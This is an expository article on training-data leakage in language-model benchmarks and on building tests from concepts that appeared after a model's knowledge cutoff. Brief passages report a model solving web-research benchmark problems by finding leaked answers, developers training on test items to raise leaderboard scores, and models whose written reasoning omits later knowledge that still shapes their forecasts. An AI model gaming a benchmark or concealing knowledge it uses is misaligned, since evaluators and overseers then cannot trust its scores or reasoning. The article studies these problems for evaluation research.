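# Using Language Models' Knowledge of Recent Events to Build Benchmarks That Resist Training-Data Leakage

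## Training-data leakage and the case for testing on recent concepts

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Researchers and companies compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A high score is weaker evidence of ability if the model saw the questions or their answers during training. Contamination, or training-data leakage, is an overlap between a model's training data and a test that lets the model score by recall instead of by the ability being tested. One way to avoid it is to ask about things nobody had written about when the model's training data ended.

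### What a model has read

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest stage uses a pretraining corpus, a huge body of text mostly from the web. Two public examples are the Pile, which ends in 2020, and DCLM-baseline, which contains 17 terabytes of text from about a decade of web crawls and ends in 2022. Developers then train the model on smaller collections of instructions, worked solutions and graded attempts. The model learns nothing more after training, so it needs a search tool to look up later events.

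A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers publish these dates. For example, OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. The stated date may differ from the real one. Anthropic gives two dates for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page that compares several models, puts the end of the model's "reliable" knowledge at February 2025, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its training data runs to July 2025. Later training stages may also use newer text than the first stage did, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) acknowledges about its own result on a physics olympiad.

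### How test items get in

Leakage happens most simply when builders post a benchmark online, a crawler collects the page, and the questions end up in a later training corpus. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so removing the original page achieves little. Some benchmarks use questions that were already online. For example, the questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition now used as a benchmark, are on the website of a maths-education company.

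Other texts reveal test answers incidentally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, traced leaked items to their source pages and found blog posts and research papers that quote test questions as examples. One paper about OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, includes a question about what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, along with the answer, a gecko. A model trained on that paper could answer correctly without any knowledge of hawks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists teaching materials and solution write-ups as sources of leakage, as well as developers who deliberately train on test items to climb a leaderboard.

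Near copies are harder to find because they share a test item's substance but little of its wording. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a different program for the same job in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched all of its later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and had language models judge the closest matches. Every MBPP exercise had at least one near copy, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single standard filter that developers use to clean their data removed more than 6.5% of the near copies of CodeForces problems, or even 1% of those for MBPP.

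Near copies of test items also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on ordinary data mixed with near copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They included four copies per test item in every 10,000 training examples, which was their estimate of the natural rate. On the other half of the items, for which the models had seen no copies, accuracy was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than for models trained on clean data. The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest of the three, since part of its gap arose because the clean version got worse late in training. Still, the experiment suggests that leakage gives a model practice at a particular type of question as well as the answers to individual items.

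### How much has leaked

Xu and colleagues built a search engine for very large text collections and looked up items from 24 benchmarks in it. They cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and computed

η = (pieces that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all pieces of the question).

A question with η of at least 80% counted as "dirty", one below 20% as clean. For large benchmarks they drew a sample of 1,000 items. The percentages of dirty items for six of the benchmarks were these:

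| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl 2025-05 | Web crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
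| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

More than a quarter of the sampled MMLU questions and about a third of the ARC questions appeared almost word for word in DCLM-baseline. (Counts elsewhere in the paper give 34.1% and 31.7% for the two ARC sets, so the decimals are not very reliable.) The 2025 crawls contain a smaller share of the questions from these three benchmarks, apparently mainly because each is a single unfiltered crawl, while DCLM-baseline draws on ten years of crawls. GPQA, by contrast, had no dirty items in the older corpora and a few in the newer ones. Across all the benchmarks, a language model classified 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline as appearing together with the correct answer.

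These figures measure the opportunity for memorisation, not whether any particular model memorised the questions or how many points it gained. They also leave out anything an exact search cannot find, such as near copies. In the table, at most 1.4% of MBPP's items are contaminated, yet every MBPP exercise had a near copy in the Olmo 3 data. The corpora differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

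SWE-bench Verified looks even cleaner, but its leakage has had the most visible consequences. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks. Each gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the repair. The model writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, leakage and faulty tests. These need separate treatment because leakage raises scores while faulty tests lower them.

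The evidence for leakage is direct. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, varying its approach each turn, to test what they could recite. GPT-5.2 produced the original repair from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that the repair had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the repair from the task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, another model checked that its questions did not reveal too much. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the tasks. It published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Xu and colleagues had found only one of the 500 tasks in either 2025 crawl. This is probably because many developers train on the open-source code repositories from which the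 tasks come, and a search of web pages covers these poorly.

The evidence of faulty tests comes from 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers reviewed these tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. That rate cannot be assumed for the other 362 tasks, which nobody audited. In one flawed task, the hidden tests fail any repair that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description.

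The two defects make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the arbitrary names that a bad test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not explicitly ask for. A rising score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect greater exposure to the benchmark in training.

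OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found leakage to be rarer and milder. It later withdrew the recommendation because it estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Leakage did not cause these faults, and using newer material would not have prevented them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore wants every leaderboard to publish an audit of its tasks as well as a check for leakage.

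### What to do about it

Benchmark builders can limit leakage by keeping a test secret, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that even restricted tests may reach later models indirectly, for instance through training on another model's output. Model developers can filter test items out of the training corpus, but this leaves most near copies in place. Builders can also reword old questions, though *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that using a language model to do this risks introducing new mistakes and biases. Another option is to invent the material. *PhantomBench* (2026) joins parts of real terms into terms that do not exist and discards any that appear in a web-scale corpus.

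The remaining option is to build new tests from events that became public after the model's training data ended. Nobody can publish a question about an event, or an essay that discusses the answer, before the event is public. If the training data really ended earlier, it contains no exact copies, near copies or discussions of the test questions, and a builder can know this without inspecting the data, which most developers keep private. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) applied the same reasoning to existing benchmarks, dividing their items into those that were probably in GPT-4's training data and those that probably were not.

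"Later material" can mean three things, which offer very different protection. A newspaper article published this morning on how to boil an egg would be text that no model has trained on, but all the information in it would be old. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks that simply collect recent exam questions or coding problems, since a question with a recent date may repeat an older one.

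A new fact is a change in the world, such as the footballer Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The player and both clubs were already familiar, and only the connection between them was new. A model trained before the move will probably name the Paris club if asked where Messi plays. Wu and colleagues collect such changes from Wikidata, a public database that records when facts became true and stopped being true, and supply a Wikipedia article revised after the change. The test then measures whether a model can find the answer in that article, which is fairer than testing it on something it had no chance to learn.

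A new concept refers to something new, usually with a new name. Covid-19 was a new concept for a model whose training data ended in mid-2019. The model had no outdated answer to give, though it could have inferred a fair amount from what it knew about other viruses.

For benchmarks, a recent concept is any word, entity, event or fact that first became public after the tested model's knowledge cutoff. Messi's transfer and Covid-19 both qualify if the cutoff is early enough, but the egg article does not qualify under any cutoff. Testing on recent concepts still does not remove the advantage of having practised a type of question. In the MuSR experiment, models improved on questions they had seen no copies of, so such practice may help a model do well on new examples without making it any better at reasoning in general.

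### Who writes the questions

Benchmarks built on recent concepts need regular replacement, because each new model has a later training cutoff and the questions in a public test can enter the next training corpus. Replacing them by hand is expensive, and Wu and colleagues note that two earlier benchmarks meant to be updated regularly had barely been updated. Their own system needs no human labour because it fills question templates from the database. Other builders use a language model to do the work.

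The generator is the language model that supplies the concepts, writes the questions or gives the answer key. The tested model is the one whose ability the benchmark measures. *NewTerm* (2024), a benchmark of newly coined words, used GPT-4 as its main generator. A second run with Claude 2.1, done to check whether the method depended on GPT-4, produced 900 questions from 300 new words from 2022. People then screened the questions.

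*NewTerm* is an example of generation from a source, in which the generator writes questions from a dated definition, article or database entry. In generation from memory, the generator names and describes recent concepts using what it learned in training, which works only if its training data runs later than the tested model's. On the published dates, GPT-6 Astra could in principle supply nine months of material that Claude Haiku 4.5 was not trained on, from August 2025 to the end of April 2026, without anyone having to look for it. But a generator working from memory can misdate or invent a concept, and it leaves no document to check the answer against. A generator working from a source can still misread it, but the answer can be checked against the source.

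## When a recent concept lies outside a model's training data

The argument from dates, that a model cannot have read about anything that became public after its training data ended, needs five premises for any particular question:

1. The builder knows when the concept first became public.
2. The builder knows when the tested model's training data really ends, and that date is earlier.
3. No later stage of training added newer text.
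4. The model has no search tool during the test.
5. The answer does not follow from older knowledge.

If all five premises hold, the model cannot answer by recalling a leaked item. The last premise is unrelated to leakage, but without it the question would test old knowledge presented as recent. Switching off a search tool is easy, while the other premises are harder to ensure. It is hardest to establish when the training data really ends.

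### Dating the concept

A concept often becomes public before its official date. Joe Biden met Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023, but the meeting was announced on 8 November, and the press had discussed a possible visit in October. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports testing a version of GPT-4o on this case. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023, and at first it showed no knowledge of the meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date. They could not tell whether newer text had leaked into its training data or it had guessed well from October's reports.

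The dates on web pages can mislead too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated from January to September 2024. One page dated 14 January highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and search engines often have no reliable record of when a page first appeared.

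### Where the training data really ends

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that answers may be out of date, but Paleka and colleagues caution that the training data may still include later material. They regard the model's release date as the only strict limit on how recent the data can be, provided the developer does not change the model afterwards. If the release date can't be used, they suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff.

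Outsiders can also estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They discarded most of these by hand, including one that asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo, and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. Each tested model answers from memory and is told to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another model marks the answers from 0 to 2, and its marks agreed closely with two human annotators' marks on a sample of 500 questions. A statistical procedure then looks for one or more dates at which the average mark drops sharply.

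The estimate often disagrees with the developer's date, and with the date that the model gives when asked:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | LLMLagBench estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023 and Sept 2023 |
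| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |

The models' own answers are the least useful of the three. gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, gives a date almost three years earlier than the developer's. A benchmark builder who relied on that date would treat almost three years of news the model already knows as new to it.

The estimates also need careful reading, because Pęzik and colleagues report the earliest probable cutoff, and a model's training data may extend past it. Claude Sonnet 4's last sharp drop falls in December 2024, and it scores 0 on their leaderboard for both February and March 2025. Yet its system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, describes training on public web data "as of March 2025". A concept from February 2025 would have looked safe based on either the estimate or the January date in the table, although the model may well have been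 trained on text about it. A low score shows that a model cannot recall events reliably, but the model may still have seen them in training.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops went through separate phases of training. I doubt that this explains the earlier drop in the table. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. Harder questions from March 2023 on, or thinner web coverage of the events behind them, would explain the shared timing better.

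Two other methods look inside the model instead of asking it questions. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model predicts the text of monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They call the best-predicted month the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, it was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. For the RedPajama models, it fell in 2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New web crawls contain much old text, and the filters that remove duplicates miss slightly different versions of the same article.

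van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, use grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model expects "was". They raise the year until "is", "are" or "will" become more likely than "was" or "were", and take that year as the model's implicit present. Across 13 models it missed the true end of the pretraining data by 0.85 years on average, against 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. This is a clear improvement, but an error of ten months is still too large for deciding whether a concept from a particular September is safe. Both methods also require access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial models do not offer.

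Benchmark builders cannot replace a cautious upper limit with any of these estimates, which are more useful for finding out what a generator knows.

### Later training, search tools and deduction

A stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining corpus. Paleka and colleagues note that developers later collect users' preferences between answers, which can carry a little newer information. The Claude 4 system card lists data from the web, contractors and consenting users, but the quoted passage gives the March 2025 date only for the web data.

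Later stages of training can change which year a model gives as the current one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tracked this in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Before instruction training, its answers to ten requests for the current year averaged between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards, all ten answers were 2023, the most common year in the instruction data. This probably also helps explain why models misreport their cutoffs, since their answers about cutoffs reflect the examples used late in training more than how recent the pretraining data is.

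A model can also receive newer facts after training through its system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt on Anthropic's Claude website mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. A tester can avoid this by using the model without the company's prompt.

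A model with a search tool can look up a new concept, and sometimes the benchmark's answers too. Anthropic revised the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.6 after a second round of checking found more such cases on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research. In one configuration, the improved check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran these problems again, and the model still solved five. The overall score fell only slightly, from 82.62% to 82.07%.

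Deduction is harder to rule out. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth II lived to be 100, and the model knows that the answer is already settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another could be deduced in a similar way. Some claims about new events also follow from facts that were public long before. A model can also guess correctly. If it knows nothing about a tennis semi-final, it still has an even chance of picking which of the two players won.

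### The usable window

When a generator works from memory, its own training data has to include the concept. The premises above concern only the tested model, so this adds a second limit. Write *T* for the tested model's cutoff, *G* for the generator's cutoff and *c* for the date on which the concept first became public. The concept is usable only if

T < c < G.

Suppose a government announces a new tax credit in September 2024, with no earlier publicity. The tested model's cutoff is June 2024 and the generator's is January 2025. The announcement falls between the two cutoffs, so the generator can describe the tax credit, but the tested model has never read about it. The window for this pair of models runs from July to December 2024.

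Now a developer releases a model with a cutoff of March 2025. Its training data may include the announcement, newspaper columns about who qualifies, and perhaps the benchmark itself if the builder put it online. The dates no longer rule out leakage, though they don't prove it. The old generator cannot write a replacement, because the new benchmark would need a concept that appeared after March 2025, and the generator's knowledge ends in January 2025.

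A generator also cannot be used to test itself, because *T* would equal *G* and no date would lie between them. When several models are compared, the window has to start at the latest of their cutoffs, which shortens it further. The strongest models are often the newest, so a benchmark builder may have no generator trained on more recent data than they were.

Even where the inequality leaves a window, the last part of it is weak, because models know little about the months just before their cutoff. The monthly marks on the Pęzik and colleagues leaderboard, out of 2, show how differently knowledge can fade:

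| Months from stated cutoff | GPT-5 (Sept 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (Jan 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Aug 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 before | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| 6 before | 1.64 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 before | 1.86 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 2 before | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| Cutoff month | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2 after | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge barely declines until two months before its cutoff, then drops abruptly. Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost nothing for the last months of its training data, which runs to August 2025 according to Anthropic. GPT-5 still answers a few questions correctly about events after its stated cutoff, which could come from guesses or later training. Each figure is based on only about 30 questions. Refusals also lower scores, and a model may refuse to answer questions about an event covered in its training data. In *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable world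 events, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often, even on events before its cutoff.

This fading is expected, because people keep writing about an event for years and a corpus that ends soon afterwards contains only the first reports. A builder should therefore set *T* to the latest date that any of the tested model's training text might have, and *G* to the last date up to which the generator's knowledge is reliable. Anthropic publishes both kinds of date. They are five months apart for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both.

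Fading would also shorten the nine months of material that GPT-6 Astra could use to test Claude Haiku 4.5. If GPT-6 Astra's knowledge faded as GPT-5's did, with marks below 1 for the last three months, six of those months would be dependable. If it faded as Claude Opus 4.5's did, only August and September 2025 would be.

Generating questions from a source removes the upper limit. A generator that is given an official description of the tax credit does not need to have learned about the credit in training, so the only remaining condition is *T* < *c*. An older model can write the questions, and so can the tested model, though a model may have an unfair advantage on questions in its own style. The benchmark still expires as newer models arrive, but the builder can write a new one from the latest news instead of waiting for a generator trained on more recent data.

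### Questions with and without a definition

A question about an unfamiliar concept can test different abilities, depending on what information accompanies it. LLMLagBench asks closed-book questions, which come with no background information. For example, it asks who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A model whose training data ended in November 2024 cannot know that it was Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare, however well it reasons. A benchmark of closed-book questions about recent concepts would therefore rank models largely by the age of their training data.

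Closed-book questions show whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, though this doesn't measure its reasoning. After its last detected drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about 95% of the questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%. Model size may also affect the rate, since the larger version of Google's Gemma 3 declined 46% and the smaller one 13%.

An open-book question comes with a definition or an article. In the tax credit example, the model would receive the rules and a description of a family, and would have to work out whether the family qualifies. Every tested model has the facts it needs, so an older one is at no disadvantage. If the rules state an income limit, a model can answer a question about that limit by finding the right sentence, but applying several rules to a new case takes more reasoning.

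The dates still matter when the definition is supplied. A model with a cutoff of March 2025 may have been trained on a newspaper column that works through the case of a similar family, and could answer without using the supplied rules. Its score would then reflect recall of the credit as well as reading and reasoning, while the older model's score would not include that recall.

### Telling a newer model to ignore what it knows

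If testers could make the newer model answer as if it were still June 2024 just by telling it to, they could reuse every expired benchmark. Researchers who test forecasting have a strong interest in this because they are running out of questions that were settled after every model's cutoff.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tried it on four tasks. In one, the model has to give the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, while pretending that the event has not happened yet. A correct date counts as leakage. They counted only events whose dates the model could recall when free to do so. The figures below are leakage rates in per cent, first when the prompt only set the pretended date and then when it also forbade later information:

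| Model | Pretended date | Date only | Later information forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 week before the event | 67.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 year before | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 week before | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 year before | 86.1 | 71.7 |

The instruction helped GPT-4o a good deal but Gemini hardly at all. Leakage was generally worst for events soon after the pretended date. This is a problem for benchmarks of recent concepts, which tend to fall within months of a cutoff. Having the model check its own answer helped Gemini most, but it still leaked 20% of the dates for events one week after the pretended date. In another task, which asked for notable research papers published before a given date, no prompt brought leakage below 38%.

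A model can also stop leaking true answers and still give useless ones. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for share prices a year ahead, telling it not to use later information cut the rate at which it leaked the true price from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' rose from $72 to $491.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date works better when the question asks directly about something that changed later. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that three models switched to the older answer 82.5% of the time on plain facts, such as who is president, and 70.0% of the time on words with new meanings, such as "TikTok". The rate was only 19.2% when the question didn't ask about the later event but the event affected the answer. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 2018 should say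 that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hadn't happened yet, but the models mostly still said 2021. Two models trained to reason at length succeeded on roughly 50% and 70% of such questions.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved on these prompts by having the model first restate its pretended cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its year. On 900 historical events, success rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the correct answer under the pretended cutoff was always that the event had not occurred, so a prompt that merely made the model say "no" more often would also have scored well. The results on questions about indirect influence are more convincing. GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 51% to 66%, though it still answered a third of them incorrectly.

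In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions, some settled before every model's training cutoff and the rest after. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models did better on questions whose outcomes may have appeared in their training data. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

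The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also looked at questions settled in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to around the end of the year, scored 0.136 (lower is better), although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both. This compares only two models, but the result is hard to explain by question difficulty.

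Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Among the models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the pretended cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. Gao and colleagues found better results for such models, but they used a different measure. They counted whether an answer changed, while forecast accuracy can also reveal knowledge that slightly shifts a probability without appearing in the text.

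## How builders find recent concepts and check that they are new

A builder who wants concepts from a particular period has to find candidates and then establish when each one became public. The quickest way to find candidates is to ask a newer language model, but the better-documented benchmarks start from dated records, such as a dictionary's list of new entries, a public database or a news site. These dates rarely mark the first public mention, so a concept dated after a model's training cutoff may still appear in its training data.

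### Asking a newer model

In generation from memory, the builder asks the generator for concepts that emerged after the tested model's cutoff, each with a definition and a date. If the cutoff is June 2024, the builder might ask for 100 health policies that governments first announced after that month. The builder then merges duplicates, including different names for the same concept. Finally, someone looks up each remaining concept in sources that the generator did not write, to confirm that it exists and find its earliest mention. Asking the generator to check its own list adds little, because its answers would come from the same memory. The date printed on a web page can also mislead, as the Nobel Peace Prize example showed. Records that keep every version are safer, such as a Wikipedia article's edit history or the Internet Archive's dated copies of web pages.

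Published examples of this procedure are scarce, and the closest match documents little of it. In *Can LLMs Learn New Concepts Incrementally without Forgetting?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2024) built a dataset called Concept-1K to study whether a model can learn new concepts one after another without losing the earlier ones, which requires concepts the model does not already know. They used GPT-4 to generate 600 concepts for each of six domains, such as economy, culture and health, for a total of 3,600. They then removed by hand those they considered "outdated, vague, or imaginary" and kept 1,023, or 28%. A name could have at most three words, the concept had to be attracting wide attention, and it should "preferably" have emerged after January 2022. Their account of the construction omits the prompt and the number of concepts rejected for each reason, and it mentions no outside source for the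 dates.

The date requirement seems to have had little effect. Zheng and colleagues say the dataset's concepts emerged after January 2022, but their list includes Quantum Mechanics, Letters of Credit, Government Bonds, Printmaking and Organic Farming. Their introduction gives the metaverse and quantum computing as examples of recent concepts, although a novelist coined the word "metaverse" in 1992 and physicists were discussing quantum computers in the early 1980s. A later paper, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), reuses the dataset and illustrates it with Groundwater Recharge, the process by which rain refills underground water.

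The generator's training data may not have included any concepts from the requested period. Zheng and colleagues call their generator only GPT-4, and the knowledge cutoff depends on the version. According to *NewTerm*, the June 2023 version had a cutoff of September 2021, and a version from November 2023 had one of April 2023. The November version could have produced concepts from January 2022 to April 2023. For the June version, the window T < c < G is empty, because the concepts had to appear after January 2022, four months after its cutoff. It could have produced only older concepts or invented ones.

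Builders also have to remove duplicates that are worded or capitalized differently. The list of 1,023 entries contains both "In-game Advertising" and "In-Game Advertising", both "Neobanks" and "Neobanks Emergence", and ten entries that begin with "Virtual Reality", so it covers fewer than 1,023 separate concepts. A large quota probably encourages this, since a generator that can't produce more new concepts can still add a noun to an old one.

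As evidence that the concepts are new, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score close to zero on the questions before training on them. However, an answer must match the stored answer word for word to count as correct. For a question about the effect of groundwater recharge on water tables, the stored answer is "water table rise", so "higher water tables" would be marked wrong. GPT-4 wrote the stored answers itself, so its near-zero score is hard to explain by ignorance of the concepts. Its accuracy rose to 10.2% when the prompt included one solved question chosen at random from the dataset. Such an example shows the expected style of answer but usually gives no information about the concept being tested. The low scores therefore reflect the strict marking at least in part, and they cannot show that the concepts were new.

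Concept-1K mostly illustrates old concepts being mistaken for new ones. A harder case is an old concept with a new name. In November 2022 the World Health Organization renamed monkeypox "mpox". The training data of a model trained until that summer would include a great deal about the disease but not the new name. A builder who searched that data only for "mpox" would find nothing and mistake the disease for a new concept. The check also has to cover earlier names and descriptions.

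Generators can also misdate concepts that existed for years before they became famous, because most of the text they learn from about these concepts was written after that point. Concept-1K includes mRNA vaccines, which most people first heard of in 2020 but scientists had been developing for decades. Invented concepts are easier to catch, because a search for an independent source finds nothing. The search can still seem to confirm an invented concept if its name resembles a real one, or if someone has already published machine-written text about it.

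A generator that selects concepts from memory also favours famous ones, particularly those that people discuss in English. Its training data contains thousands of articles about an American election and perhaps three about a new land law in Laos. Concept-1K strengthened this tendency by requiring concepts to have received wide attention. Famous events tend to get the most advance coverage, so an older model's training data is more likely to include articles about them from before their official date.

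### Dictionaries and slang sites

A builder can avoid relying on the generator's memory by taking new terms from dictionaries. *NewTerm* uses the update logs in which Cambridge, Collins and Oxford list additions to their online dictionaries. Its 2022 edition draws on about 4,200 terms added from January 2022 to March 2023, and its 2023 edition draws on about 2,900 added from April 2023 to March 2024. The builders kept 300 terms for each edition, divided equally among new words, new phrases and old words with new meanings.

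They chose the terms by two measurements. One was how often a term already appeared online, which they estimated from the number of Google results for the exact term before the collection period began. The other was how hard its meaning was to guess. They gave an older GPT-4 the spelling of each term and asked it to deduce the meaning. A second program turned the guess and the dictionary definition into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, that represent their meanings, and the builders compared these using

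cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A value near 1 means the guess was close to the definition. The 2022 edition used the GPT-4 version with a cutoff of September 2021, and the 2023 edition used the one with a cutoff of April 2023. All terms had to be hard to guess. New words and phrases also had to be rare online, while old words with new meanings had to be common.

Dictionary editors usually wait for evidence that a word has lasted before they add it, and these filters partly make up for that delay. The Oxford English Dictionary added "OMG" in 2011, although its earliest example comes from a 1917 letter. *NewTerm*'s filters would probably reject "OMG", since millions of earlier pages contained it and the model could define it. An obscure old word could still pass, because few pages use it and a model may fail to define it.

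The filters work less well for old words with new meanings. One of *NewTerm*'s examples is "doctor" in the sense of fatally injuring a person or animal. Google's count covers every use of the word, so it cannot show when people began using it in this sense. The older GPT-4 will presumably guess a common meaning, whether or not it has read the rare one. The Oxford English Dictionary records the history of English, so its updates can add senses that have long been in use. Builders therefore need a sense's earliest quotation, rather than the date of the update, to tell how old it is.

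*NewTerm* chooses terms that GPT-4 fails to guess, then tests the same two GPT-4 versions on them. Choosing terms that a particular model fails to guess tends to lower that model's score relative to others, even if it knows as many new words as they do. The chosen terms are also harder than new words in general, so scores on them don't measure how much trouble a typical new word causes.

Slang sites record new expressions sooner than dictionaries because nobody has to wait for an editor. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SLANG*, took theirs from Urban Dictionary, where users submit definitions and vote on them. They started with 7,220 entries added after January 2022 and filtered them as follows:

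| Filter | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entry added after January 2022 | – | 7,220 |
| More than 80% of votes negative | 5,463 | 1,757 |
| Obscene or hateful content | 1,328 | 429 |
| Already known to a model | 21 | 408 |

Most of the filtering was for quality. The votes help remove private jokes and words that only their inventor uses, though an entry with 75% negative votes would stay. The check for existing knowledge removed only 21 of the last 429 entries, or about 5%. This could mean that the date filter had already removed most of the known entries, or that the check was weak.

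To check that the expressions were new, Mei and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter out those it knew, following an earlier method. They also ran a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find a phrase hidden in a long text. This test normally measures how well a model searches a long text. A model can find a phrase whether or not it is familiar, so the result is weak evidence of whether the phrase was in its training data.

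The date filter is also not fully reliable. Mei and colleagues give April 2021 as the cutoff of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which would leave at least eight months before the first entries, but *NewTerm* gives September 2021 for that version, which leaves only about four. Mei and colleagues explain that the gap allows for phrases that spread online before anyone added them to Urban Dictionary. However, a gap of a few months doesn't exclude much older expressions, because a user can define one that has circulated for ten years.

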